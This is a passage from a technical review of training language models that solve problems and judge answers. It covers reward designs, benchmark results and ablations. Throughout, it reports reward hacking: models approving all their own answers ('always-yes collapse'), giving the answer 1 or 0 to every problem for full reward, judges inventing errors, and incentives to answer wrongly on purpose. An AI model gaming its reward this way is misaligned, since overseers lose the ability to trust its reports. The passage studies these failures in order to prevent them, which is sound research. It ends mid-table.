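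The judge also worked better with its own solver's answers. On MathVista, its accuracy was 65.0% when it picked from eight of its own answers and 60.5% when it picked from eight written by the solver-only model. The solver-only model scored 60.8% when it picked from those same answers.

### A graded reward in FABSVer

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) also puts the solution and the verdict in one output, but uses a single reward that is higher for right answers. A right answer earns 1 if the model marks it "correct" and 0.5 if it doesn't. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model marks it "incorrect" and 0 otherwise.

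A model that always marks itself "incorrect" now earns 0.5 when it solves the problem and 0.25 when it fails, so it has no reason to write a wrong answer on purpose. The reward can still encourage the model to give verdicts without checking its answers. If it solves a fraction $p$ of the problems, marking everything "correct" earns $p$ on average and marking everything "incorrect" earns $0.25 + 0.25p$, so always marking "correct" earns more once the model is right more than a third of the time.

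Pan and colleagues saw this early in training, when the model called almost all of its answers correct. Its judging reward rose only because its answers were improving. It learned to recognise its own errors later, once its solving was improving more slowly. In the first phase, the solving and judging curves would both have risen, which would have looked like mutual improvement although the model had learned nothing about judging.

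They used the same base models and training problems as RISE, and copied the scores for RISE and its solver-only control from *Trust, But Verify*. All scores below are for single attempts.

| Model | Solver-only | RISE | FABSVer without resets | FABSVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 33.9 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 44.1 |

FABSVer beats the solver-only models by 1.4 to 2.6 points, but the gain may not come from judging. Every four passes through the data, Pan and colleagues replace the reference copy in GRPO's drift penalty with the current model, which lets the model keep changing. These resets could help any solver, and without them FABSVer scores slightly below RISE at 3B and 7B.

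The remaining lead at 1.5B may have another explanation. Before reinforcement learning, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models on 5,000 correct responses from the 7B model's training run, because the smaller models had trouble with the output format. The copied control also used PPO instead of GRPO. Without a solver-only run under FABSVer's own settings, the table can't show how much judging added.

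The time saving is clearer. The model writes its verdict in the same output as its solution, so it doesn't need separate judging runs. FABSVer took between 51% and 71% of RISE's training time.

### A much larger training run

All of these joint-training experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for each token. The team trained specialist models for different subjects and then merged them into one. Training for tool use took place in more than 10,000 simulated environments, with up to 32,000 running at once.

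The closest thing to judging in the team's main account is a "Heavy Thinking" mode, in which the model follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, then combines and refines the results. An extra stage of reinforcement learning trains it to combine them. To combine conflicting attempts well, the model has to weigh them against each other. But the mode works by using more computation at test time, so higher scores with it don't show that the model's first attempts improved.

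The team does report an ablation for an earlier stage of training, comparing its old data recipe with one that added synthetic examples of planning and tool use. With the new recipe, the model was more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use. This result supports adding the examples, but it doesn't isolate any effect of learning to judge. The final model's scores don't either, because they reflect the combined effects of the new data, the environments, the merging and the reinforcement learning.

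## Training a solver with feedback from a separate judge

In SPARK and RISE, a rule-based checker set the solver's reward, so a better judge could help the solver only through the weights the two shared. Feedback from a separate judge guides the solver's training directly, so the judge's errors matter much more. The best test is to swap one judge for another, keep everything else the same, and measure the solver's first attempts with no judge present. Only some studies of this design come close to that test.

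### Two models that train in turns

In *RL Tango* (2025), the solver and the judge are separate networks. The solver starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the judge from Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. After a short warm-up for the judge, training alternates between three updates of the solver and one of the judge.

The judge marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole. The solver's reward has two parts. A rule-based checker gives 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each of the solution's $K$ steps adds $1/K$ if the judge marked it correct and subtracts $1/K$ if the judge marked it incorrect.

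Suppose a solver lists the primes below 20, adds them and states the total, but includes 1 in the list. The checker gives the whole solution 0. An accurate judge gives the three steps −1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which puts the blame on the first. The training algorithm computes an advantage from each part and combines them:

$$A = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{steps}}$$

With GRPO, $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and falls towards 0.001, so the solver gains less and less from fooling the judge.

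The judge receives a reward of 1 if its final verdict agrees with the checker, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. Early in training, most of the solver's answers were wrong, so the judge quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers fixed this by giving extra weight to its verdicts on whichever kind of answer was rarer, right or wrong.

After 200 solver steps, the solver averaged 46.1 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for the same model trained with GRPO and the checker alone. These scores are for single attempts with no judge present. The AIME 2025 score doubled, but that is only three more problems out of 30. The gains of 6.8 points on MATH500 and 7.0 on OlympiadBench are more convincing because those benchmarks are much larger. The average on four tests outside mathematics also rose, from 57.6 to 61.1. Two other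 reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

Both solvers were trained for the same number of steps, but Tango uses more compute because it also generates a judgment of every solution and trains a second model. The extra compute probably doesn't explain the result. On MATH500, Tango matched in 60 steps what GRPO alone reached in 200, so it would still be ahead if each step took twice as much compute.

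Part of the gain could come from the way the algorithm scores steps. Suppose the judge calls every step correct in two solutions, one with 4 steps and one with 8. Each step earns 1/4 in the short solution and 1/8 in the long one, so the average step reward is 2/12, or 1/6. Relative to that average, the short solution's steps add up to $4(1/4 - 1/6) = +1/3$ and the long solution's to $8(1/8 - 1/6) = -1/3$. Even a judge that approved everything would therefore push the solver towards solutions with fewer steps. Training with such a judge would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

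The researchers compared a trained judge with a frozen one, but on a toy task in which the solver had to join the last letters of up to 12 words. The solver and judge were both small models (1.5B parameters). Training both produced the best solver. With the judge frozen, the solver made no progress for the first 20 steps, then improved as the weight on the judge's feedback decreased, but finished below a solver trained without a judge.

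This experiment varies only the judge, and it shows that a bad judge can be worse than none. It doesn't show that the judge has to keep learning alongside the solver, because the frozen judge had learned little more than the output format. Training a solver with a frozen copy of the finished judge would separate the benefit of an accurate judge from the benefit of one that keeps learning.

In a third run, the researchers froze the solver, and the judge soon stopped improving. The two models share no parameters, so the solver could have helped the judge only by giving it new solutions to mark. In the main experiment, the final judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 32.6 for the instruction-tuned model of the same size.

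### Seven judges, one training recipe

*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of judge quality using real mathematics problems. The researchers used seven judges, one at a time, to train the same solver. For each problem, the solver wrote four answers, and the judge marked each one right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The researchers then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the solver on the pairs by DPO.

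One of the seven was their own judge, Libra-RM-32B-MATH. They fine-tuned it on DeepSeek-R1 judgments that reached the right verdict, then trained it with GRPO. Both stages also included problems for it to solve.

The solver generally improved more when the judge was more accurate. With the Libra judge, a 7B solver's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.7% on AIME 2024 and from 39.2% to 43.3% on AIME 2025. An 8B solver built on Llama rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on AIME 2025. The researchers averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the noise.

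There is a good reason why accuracy predicted usefulness here. Zhou and colleagues measured it on 3,740 solutions, exactly half of them correct. On such a set, a judge that accepts a share $T$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones has an accuracy of

$$\frac{T + (1-F)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{T-F}{2}$$

The benchmark therefore measures $T-F$, which determines the strength of the solver's signal when a judge provides the reward. The Libra judge accepted 89% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.64. GPT-4.1 accepted 69% and 30%, a difference of 0.38. Many of the benchmark's problems come from AIME 2024 and 2025, which the researchers also used to test the solvers.

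This is close to the ideal experiment, but the number of training pairs depends on the judge. A judge that accepts all four answers to a problem produces no pairs for it. Some of the difference between judges may therefore come from the amount of data rather than its accuracy.

The results support the claim that better judging can improve solving through feedback, even when the solver trains without an answer key. They give little evidence about whether a judge and a solver can improve each other in a loop, because the judge was much larger than the solvers, had learned from DeepSeek-R1 and labelled answers, and didn't change as the solvers improved.

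### When a more accurate judge did more harm

A similar experiment on vision-language models had a very different result. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used four frozen judges to train Qwen3-VL-2B. The solver wrote four answers to each question, and the judge scored them by answering up to six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer was faithful to the image. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO if their scores differed by at least 0.25. Only the judge's scores determined which answer was treated as better.

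| Judge | Judge accuracy, MMMU | Change in solver, MMMU | Judge accuracy, MathVista | Change in solver, MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.3% | −10.9 | 55.5% | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 19.2% | −7.9 | 65.5% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.7% | −5.9 | 35.0% | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0% | −3.4 | 66.0% | +8.6 |

All four judges helped the solver on MathVista's visual mathematics problems but harmed it on MMMU's college-level questions. In the worst case, its MMMU score fell from 17.9% to 7.0%. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

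The harm is probably real. Three of the judges also lowered a second solver's MMMU score, by 4.3 to 6.8 points, so scores fell in all seven combinations of judge and solver. The ranking of the judges by harm is less certain. The test had only 150 questions and each result averages two runs, so neighbouring rows of the table differ by about three to five questions. With the second solver, the most accurate of the three judges again did the most harm, but the least accurate did the second most.

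Lin's explanation is that a judge can be confidently wrong. If a judge scores at random, its pairs push the solver in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas a consistent misconception makes them all push the same way. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap in scores selects the cases where the judge is most confident. This explanation is plausible and resembles the earlier example of a judge that always accepts "I have checked this twice", but Lin did not measure the direction in which each judge's pairs pushed the solver.

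The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Lin defines accuracy as how often the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matches the official scorer, and calls 8% "essentially random". But random guessing would match about half the time, and a judge that matched only 8% of the time would be wrong on 92% of its verdicts. The figures may instead be how often each judge model answers the questions correctly, since Lin lists the solver's own score in the same column. In that case, the 8.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is far below the 50.6% that the same model scored on MMMU in *ViCrit*.

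The scorer looks for answers by matching text patterns and may often have missed them. If so, some of the solver's decline may be due to changes in how it wrote its answers rather than worse reasoning.

Lin recommends measuring a judge's accuracy on the target task before using it, and suggests that the judge should be at least as accurate as the solver. The two judges that did the most harm on MMMU would have passed this check, with 23.3% and 19.2% against the solver's 17.9%. The 7B judge would have failed it on MathVista, where it scored 35.0% against the solver's 46.5% but still helped. Lin's full procedure also compares the judge's accuracy on the target task with its accuracy on a task where it is known to work, and this second check would have caught the two harmful judges.

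In the MMMU comparison, Lin changed only the judge. The MathVista comparison is less controlled because the results for the 4B and 8B judges include longer training runs.

Lin also repeated the process for three rounds on MathVista with the 8B judge, starting each round from the previous round's solver. Average accuracy was 51.5% after the first round, 56.0% after the second and 58.0% after the third. The judge stayed frozen throughout, so a solver can keep improving for at least a few rounds without a better judge.

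### Proofs, and a judge for the judge

A checker that compares final answers can't determine whether a written proof is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a judge to score proofs and used the scores as the solver's reward.

The judge's training data came from 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. A model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The judge lists the flaws it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. If its output follows the required format, the judge's reward is $1 - |s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score.

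A judge can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while inventing errors that aren't there, much like the judges with unsound reasons that Lai and colleagues studied. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second judge, called a meta-verifier, which checks whether the errors in the first judge's analysis exist and justify the score. They trained it on analyses that experts had graded, then multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the first judge was trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, the rise partly reflects the judge learning to satisfy it.

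The solver writes a proof and then an analysis of its own proof. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the solver's own score, and $m$ is the rating of its analysis. A complete proof with an accurate analysis earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the solver describes the flaws accurately, and nothing if it claims that the proof is complete.

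Qiu and colleagues found that adding an answer reward to a judging reward could lead a model to write bad answers on purpose. The reward weights here remove that incentive, because a complete proof earns at least 0.76 however badly the solver assesses it, while a deliberately bad one earns at most 0.24.

The judge needs new labelled proofs to keep up with the improving solver. At first, people labelled the proofs with help from the judge's analyses. Later, the researchers automated the labelling by having the judge check each proof many times and the meta-verifier confirm any errors it reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no check found a real error, it got a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

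Repeated checking can produce better labels than any single verdict. If one check has a 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent checks have a 94% chance of finding it. But repeated checks by the same model aren't fully independent. If the judge can't detect a certain kind of flaw, every check will miss it, the proof will get a 1, and the next judge will learn to accept that flaw. Shao and colleagues used no human labels in the last two rounds, and they report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts.

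The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. But for each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, so the results reflect both the solver's ability and extensive judging at test time.

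Shao and colleagues also compared single attempts at 91 problems of their own, and their solver beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category. However, their final judge marked the attempts, and a solver trained on a judge's scores has an advantage when a version of the same judge marks the test.

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to the full loop than the other systems here. The judge trains the solver, the solver's new proofs train the judge, and the cycle repeats. The system also uses both routes at once, because each round's solver starts from the judge's parameters. The main experiments show that such a cycle can produce a very strong system. They don't show how much of its strength comes from improving the judge, because they don't vary the judge's quality or compare the solver with one trained with a fixed judge.

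### Comments that the solver can use

A score shows the solver how good an answer is, while a comment can also show it what to fix. Training a judge to write useful comments is harder than training it to give verdicts, because there is no label for the best comment.

One option is to reward the judge when the solver's revised answer is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Critique-RL*, using grade-school mathematics and a frozen solver. The judge became too cautious, and its feedback preserved right answers but seldom led the solver to fix wrong ones. When they instead gave most of the reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, the judge's feedback fixed more errors but also led the solver to abandon more right answers. In both cases, the judge got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

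Their solution trains the judge in two stages. The first rewards it only for correct verdicts. The second also rewards it when the solver's revised answer is correct, and penalizes it for drifting too far from the first-stage judge. On the MATH benchmark with a 3B model, the resulting judge gave the right verdict on 82.8% of answers, compared with 69.3% for the best of four other training methods. The advantage was smaller for the solver's accuracy after revision, which was 48.6%, compared with at most 46.1% with the other methods.

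Xi and colleagues varied the judge's training while keeping the solver's parameters fixed, so their comparison is informative about judges but can't show that a solver learns from them.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* also trains the solver. Wu and Raghunathan start from the observation that a mistake is easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. For example, a model that misses the error in a list of primes starting with 1 will probably spot it when it can also see the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19.

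They use one model in two roles. The teacher, $V^{\star}$, sees the problem $x$, the attempted solution $y$ and a reference solution $y^{\star}$. The student, $V_\theta$, sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes its own comments, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. In outline, it minimises

$$D\bigl(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)\;\|\;V^{\star}(\cdot \mid x,y,y^{\star})\bigr)$$

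where $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions. The full method adds a reinforcement learning reward for correct verdicts. At test time, the judge works without reference solutions.

Wu and Raghunathan compared several judges with the same fixed Qwen3-8B solver, which revised its answers over 20 rounds of comments. On hard mathematics problems, the solver's final accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained judge and 27.4% with the judge they trained. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only marginally, probably because the reward reflects whether an answer is wrong but not why. Neither ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's comments nor a reward from a meta-verifier like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 helped. The meta-verifier result is a weak test of DeepSeekMath-V2's method, because Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 instead of that paper's specially trained meta-verifier.

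To test the comments separately from the verdicts, the researchers gave the solver the true verdict every time and varied only the comment. Comments from an untrained judge raised accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points over just saying that the solution seemed wrong. Comments from the trained judge added another 3.2 points. This is good evidence that the judge had learned to write more useful comments, although the experiment only measured revision at test time.

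### Better comments, or practice at revising?

The 30% relative gain described earlier came from a later stage, in which an RLVR-trained solver practised with the judge's comments. First-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on a harder set that the original model had never solved in 32 tries. Continuing RLVR for the same number of extra steps produced no gain.

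Wu and Raghunathan also ran this stage without the trained judge, with the solver commenting on its own answers instead. The table combines the results from both sets of problems.

| Training of the solver | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| RLVR, then its own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| RLVR, then the trained judge's comments | 31.2% | 43.3% |
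| RLVR, then practice at completing half-finished reference solutions | 29.1% | 38.5% |

The trained judge raised first-attempt accuracy by 7.5 points, but the solver's own comments raised it by 6.1, so about four fifths of the gain didn't depend on a better judge. The remaining 1.4 points could easily be noise, because there were only about 300 test problems. The difference was clearer after 20 rounds of revision, when the trained judge's advantage was 3.9 points.

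The judge is almost the only difference in this comparison, but the trained judge stayed frozen, while the solver that commented on its own answers changed during training. Even so, the results suggest that practice at revising affects first attempts more than the quality of the comments does.

One likely reason is that revision gives the solver more chances to earn a reward. If the solver fails all its attempts at a problem, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Even a mediocre comment may occasionally help the solver reach a right answer, and training can then make the successful reasoning more probable. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since a solver that practised finishing half-written reference solutions improved nearly as much without receiving any comments.

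In every version, the solver's reward came from known final answers, and training the judge also required worked solutions. The judge's comments helped the solver find correct answers but didn't affect which answers were rewarded, so a mistaken comment could waste an attempt without teaching the solver that a wrong answer was correct. Relying on known answers makes the method much safer than the DPO recipe Lin tested, but it also means the method can't yet be used to train on problems without them. Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round, so it remains unknown whether the improved solver would help train a better judge.

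### Writing, where no answer key exists

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used a judge's comments to revise creative writing and research reports, which have no right answers. To test whether larger judges write more useful comments, they first replaced a smaller judge with a larger one while keeping the first draft and the solver the same. Another AI model rated the larger judges' comments as better, but on average the solver followed them barely more closely, and its revisions were barely better. When they instead kept the comments the same and used a larger solver, the revisions improved substantially.

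A judge's comment can be correct but useless to a particular solver. A strong writer may be able to fix a story after being told that its ending feels unearned, while a weaker one may need to be told which scene to add.

Kim and colleagues therefore reward a judge for how its comments work with one particular solver. An AI model is given the request, the first draft, the comment and the revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the comment identifies a real weakness, whether the solver followed it and whether that aspect of the draft improved. This addresses a flaw in rewarding the judge for revisions alone, as Xi and colleagues did in their first experiments. A capable solver may improve its draft while ignoring the comment, and the judge would still be rewarded.

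GRPO suits the judge's training because the judge writes several comments on the same draft and the same solver revises the draft separately in response to each, so the differences in reward come mostly from the comments. The solver then trains with DPO on pairs in which the revision was better than the original draft. Judge and solver training alternate so that the judge can adapt as the solver improves.

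A judge with 8 billion parameters trained this way was more useful than an untrained judge with 120 billion. It also beat judges rewarded only for the quality of their comments or only for the quality of the revisions. Alternating between training the judge and training the solver worked better than keeping the trained judge fixed, and raised a Qwen3-8B solver's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72.

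The fixed judge in this comparison had already been properly trained, which makes the comparison the kind of test that *RL Tango* lacks on real tasks. Its weakness is that an AI model supplies the judge's reward and AI models also mark the tests, including GPT-4o-mini for HelloBench and GPT-4.1-mini for DeepResearch-Gym. If these models all favor, say, longer and more elaborate prose, the solver could learn to write that way and its scores would rise on every test. Ratings by human readers would help to rule this out.

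### Experiments that are expensive to check

Some tasks have answers that take a lot of computation to check. For example, testing whether a change to a machine-learning program improves it usually requires training the model again. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to predict the result from a short description of the change.

The data came from about 28,000 real comparisons between a program and a modified version. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on critiques by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The 9B judge was 60.7% accurate at predicting whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference, compared with 63.3% for the 35B judge and 46.6% for Gemini.

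The judges had to compare the two programs on a fixed list of criteria before reaching a verdict. When Bai and colleagues let a judge reason freely instead, its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 40.3% during reinforcement learning with GRPO as its analyses became shorter and more superficial, even though every reward came from a real experiment.

They then ran the same search program with different judges, keeping everything else fixed. In each round, Gemini proposed 16 ideas, the judge picked the most promising one, and the program tested only that idea.

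| Judge that picks the idea | Average score in 11 areas |
|---|---|
| None | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9 |
| Qwen 9B, untrained | 39.2 |
| Qwen 9B, trained | 41.5 |
| Qwen 35B, untrained | 39.3 |
| Qwen 35B, trained | 41.4 |

Training the judge raised the solver's score by a little over 2 points at both judge sizes, but the solver did no better with the more accurate 35B judge than with the 9B one. The largest gain over using no judge was in language modelling, where the score rose from 18.0 to 32.6 with the trained 9B judge. This gain accounts for about half of that judge's overall lead over no judge, but almost none of it came from training the judge, since the score was 32.5 with the untrained 9B model.

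This is a well-controlled comparison of judges, but only for test-time selection.

Bai and colleagues also used the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. When the judge was confident, its prediction served as the reward, and when it was uncertain, the program ran the real experiment. This allowed 2.75 times as many training updates for the same number of experiments. The extra updates are useful only if the judge's confident predictions are usually right, and those predictions may become less reliable as the proposer learns which ideas the judge rates highly. Running experiments on the uncertain cases prevents this problem only if the judge's confidence drops on the ideas it gets wrong.

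## Models that supply their own reward

The judges in the last section were separate from the solver, and most depended on an answer key, expert labels or a stronger model. In the purest form of self-reward, a single model solves a problem, judges its own answer and learns from that judgment.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow instructions using rewards it gave itself. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on examples written by people. In each of two rounds, the model then answered requests and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained it on the results with DPO. They expected judging and answering to improve each other, as skills can transfer between tasks when a model trains on many at once. Both skills improved, and the final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model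 compares the answers.

That result is evidence of better answers to everyday requests, at least as scored by an AI judge, but not of better reasoning. DPO also gave the method some protection against a judge that scores every answer the same, because such a judge produces no pairs to train on. Later researchers removed that protection by using the model's verdict directly as a reward.

### Why accepting everything pays

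If a fixed judge accepts a share $T$ of right answers and a share $F$ of wrong ones, a solver with accuracy $p$ has an expected reward of $F + (T-F)\,p$, as derived earlier. For example, when the solver is right 30% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.38. Because the judge is fixed, the solver can increase its reward only by changing its answers.

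If the solver and the judge are the same model, training can change $T$ and $F$ too. Raising accuracy by 10 points adds 0.06 to the expected reward, but accepting another 10% of the wrong answers adds 0.07. A solver that answered every question correctly would earn only 0.80 from this judge. If the judge accepted every answer, the model would earn the maximum of 1 with its accuracy still at 30%.

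GRPO can't correct a model that has come to give all its answers the same reward, because equal rewards provide no training signal for solving problems or judging more strictly. SPARK avoids this problem because a rule-based checker sets the solver's reward.

### Always-yes collapse

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) produced this failure in a real model and called it "always-yes collapse". They trained Cohere's Command R7B on requests such as "write exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word 'travel'". DeepSeek-R1 had turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and Command R7B answered those questions about its own responses. Responses that met only some of the requirements earned partial credit.

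The model was tested on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. This makes it easy to tell whether the model is following instructions better or just approving more of its own work. Without safeguards, the model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. The formula explains why accuracy might stop improving, but not why it fell by 19 points. One possible reason is that training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so little kept the answers from changing once the verdicts stopped being informative.

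Dash and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that the model and its judge share blind spots, so the answers the model writes most readily may also be those it is most overconfident about. The second, shown in the formula, is that an update to the shared weights can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

Their remedy has several parts. The model judges each checklist item several times, which reduces noise. It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, which it labels itself when its repeated verdicts mostly agree. Finally, a penalty lowers the probability of a "yes" on items where the verdicts were split and the response as a whole had failed. With $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ as weights, the full objective is

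$$J = J_{\text{solve}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{judge}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{yes}}$$

| Judge that supplied the reward | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
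| Rule-based checker | 200 | 87.2% |

The solver learned nothing even from the frozen copy, which could not become more lenient, so leniency was not the only problem. The model's verdicts on its own answers seem to have contained too little information from the start.

The score rose by 3.1 points with the safeguards. The first version, with labelled examples and three verdicts per item, gained only 0.9. A weaker penalty, the model's own recent answers and eight verdicts per item each added less than a point, which could be noise on a test of this size. The frozen judge gave only one verdict per item, so some of the safeguarded model's lead over it may come from the extra verdicts. The safeguarded runs also lasted only 100 steps, too short to show that the safeguards prevent a collapse that was measured over 400.

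Both the labelled examples and DeepSeek-R1's checklists bring in outside information. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the solver gained 8.5 points using DeepSeek-R1's checklists but only 1.2 using checklists written by the starting model. Dash and colleagues report no gain from self-judging without the labelled examples.

### Agreement as a reward

A model can also reward itself without writing a verdict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. If 20 answers to the prime-number problem are 77 and 12 are 78, each of the 20 earns a reward of 1. But if 78 is more common, the model learns to give that wrong answer.

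Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained without an answer key on three sets of problems. On two of them, it did about as well on new competition problems as a model trained with a key. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, it did about as well for the first 400 to 600 steps and reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained with a key. Its performance then collapsed, and by step 1,200 it was writing incoherent text and giving the answer 1 to every problem.

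This is another form of always-yes collapse. In the prime-number example, the average reward is 20/32, or 0.63, while a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward of 1 because its answers always match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model that learned to answer 0 to science problems. In one problem about how much sucrose to add to a solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward.

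Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. A developer can stop training at the peak, which the researchers could find using labelled answers for only 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems. Training also stayed stable when the majority answers came from the starting model and were never updated. Training on only the easiest third of the problems was stable too, and performed about as well as training on the full set with an answer key. This needs no labels, because developers can identify the easy problems by how often the model's answers agree. But the average reward on these problems soon settled near 0.9, which left the model little to learn. The researchers note that it could still collapse with longer training.

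Performance roughly doubled at its peak, but the size of these early gains warrants some caution because the same model also improved a great deal when Shao and colleagues assigned rewards by coin toss. Shafayat and colleagues also saw broadly similar patterns in Qwen3-14B-Base, but that model belongs to the same family as the first.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

Agreement works as a reward even though it can reinforce wrong answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, rewarding the majority answer drives the model towards whichever answer it already finds most likely, right or wrong. But training covers many problems at once, and they share the same weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang found that, at ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output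 on that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch.

A wrong majority answer therefore does little damage unless many wrong answers push the model in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of problems, while the useful signal in a large batch grows almost in proportion to that number. Quadrupling the batch size roughly doubles the total error and almost quadruples the signal.

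Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting an answer key. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share based on answer length lowered the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they reversed about 30% this way, the similarity became negative. This supports Lin's suggestion that a judge's consistent misconceptions do more harm than its random errors. It also fits the collapse, since a model that answers 1 to everything makes the same error on every problem.

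The two kinds of training led to different results even while their updates looked nearly the same. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, training with majority voting had raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and training with an answer key had raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the majority answer over 64 attempts had risen by only 2.6 points after training with majority voting, and by 9.9 after training with the key.

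That second measure matters more for a loop, because here the majority answer is the judge. Most of the gain without labels came from the model learning to give, on its first attempt, the answer it already gave most often. Once it does that reliably, further training adds little, because the judge has barely improved.

Wilson and colleagues also found that majority answers from a frozen starting model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but gave much less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues got comparable final results from frozen answers. Both findings could be right, because the first concerns individual updates and the second concerns whole training runs.

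Other methods try to make agreement a safer reward. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that compares answers across related questions and another that steps in when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. These can slow the process, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers, with "no independent guarantee of correctness".

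### Agents that write their own guidance

An agent finding and buying a product on a website may take a dozen actions before it learns whether it succeeded. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had the agent assess its progress before each action by writing a short reason and a label of positive, neutral or negative. The agent reads this assessment before choosing its next action, and the label can also serve as a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1.

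The total reward for an episode is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is usually 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, $r_t$ is the agent's own reward at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much its own rewards count. With $\lambda$ at 1, an agent that called all 15 steps of a shopping episode positive would earn 1.5 from its own labels, more than it earns for buying the right product. Wang and colleagues therefore kept $\lambda$ at 0 for the first 40 training steps, raised it to 1 by step 50, and lowered it back to 0 between steps 70 and 80.

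| Training of Qwen3-1.7B on the shopping task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Environment reward, no guidance | 32.0% |
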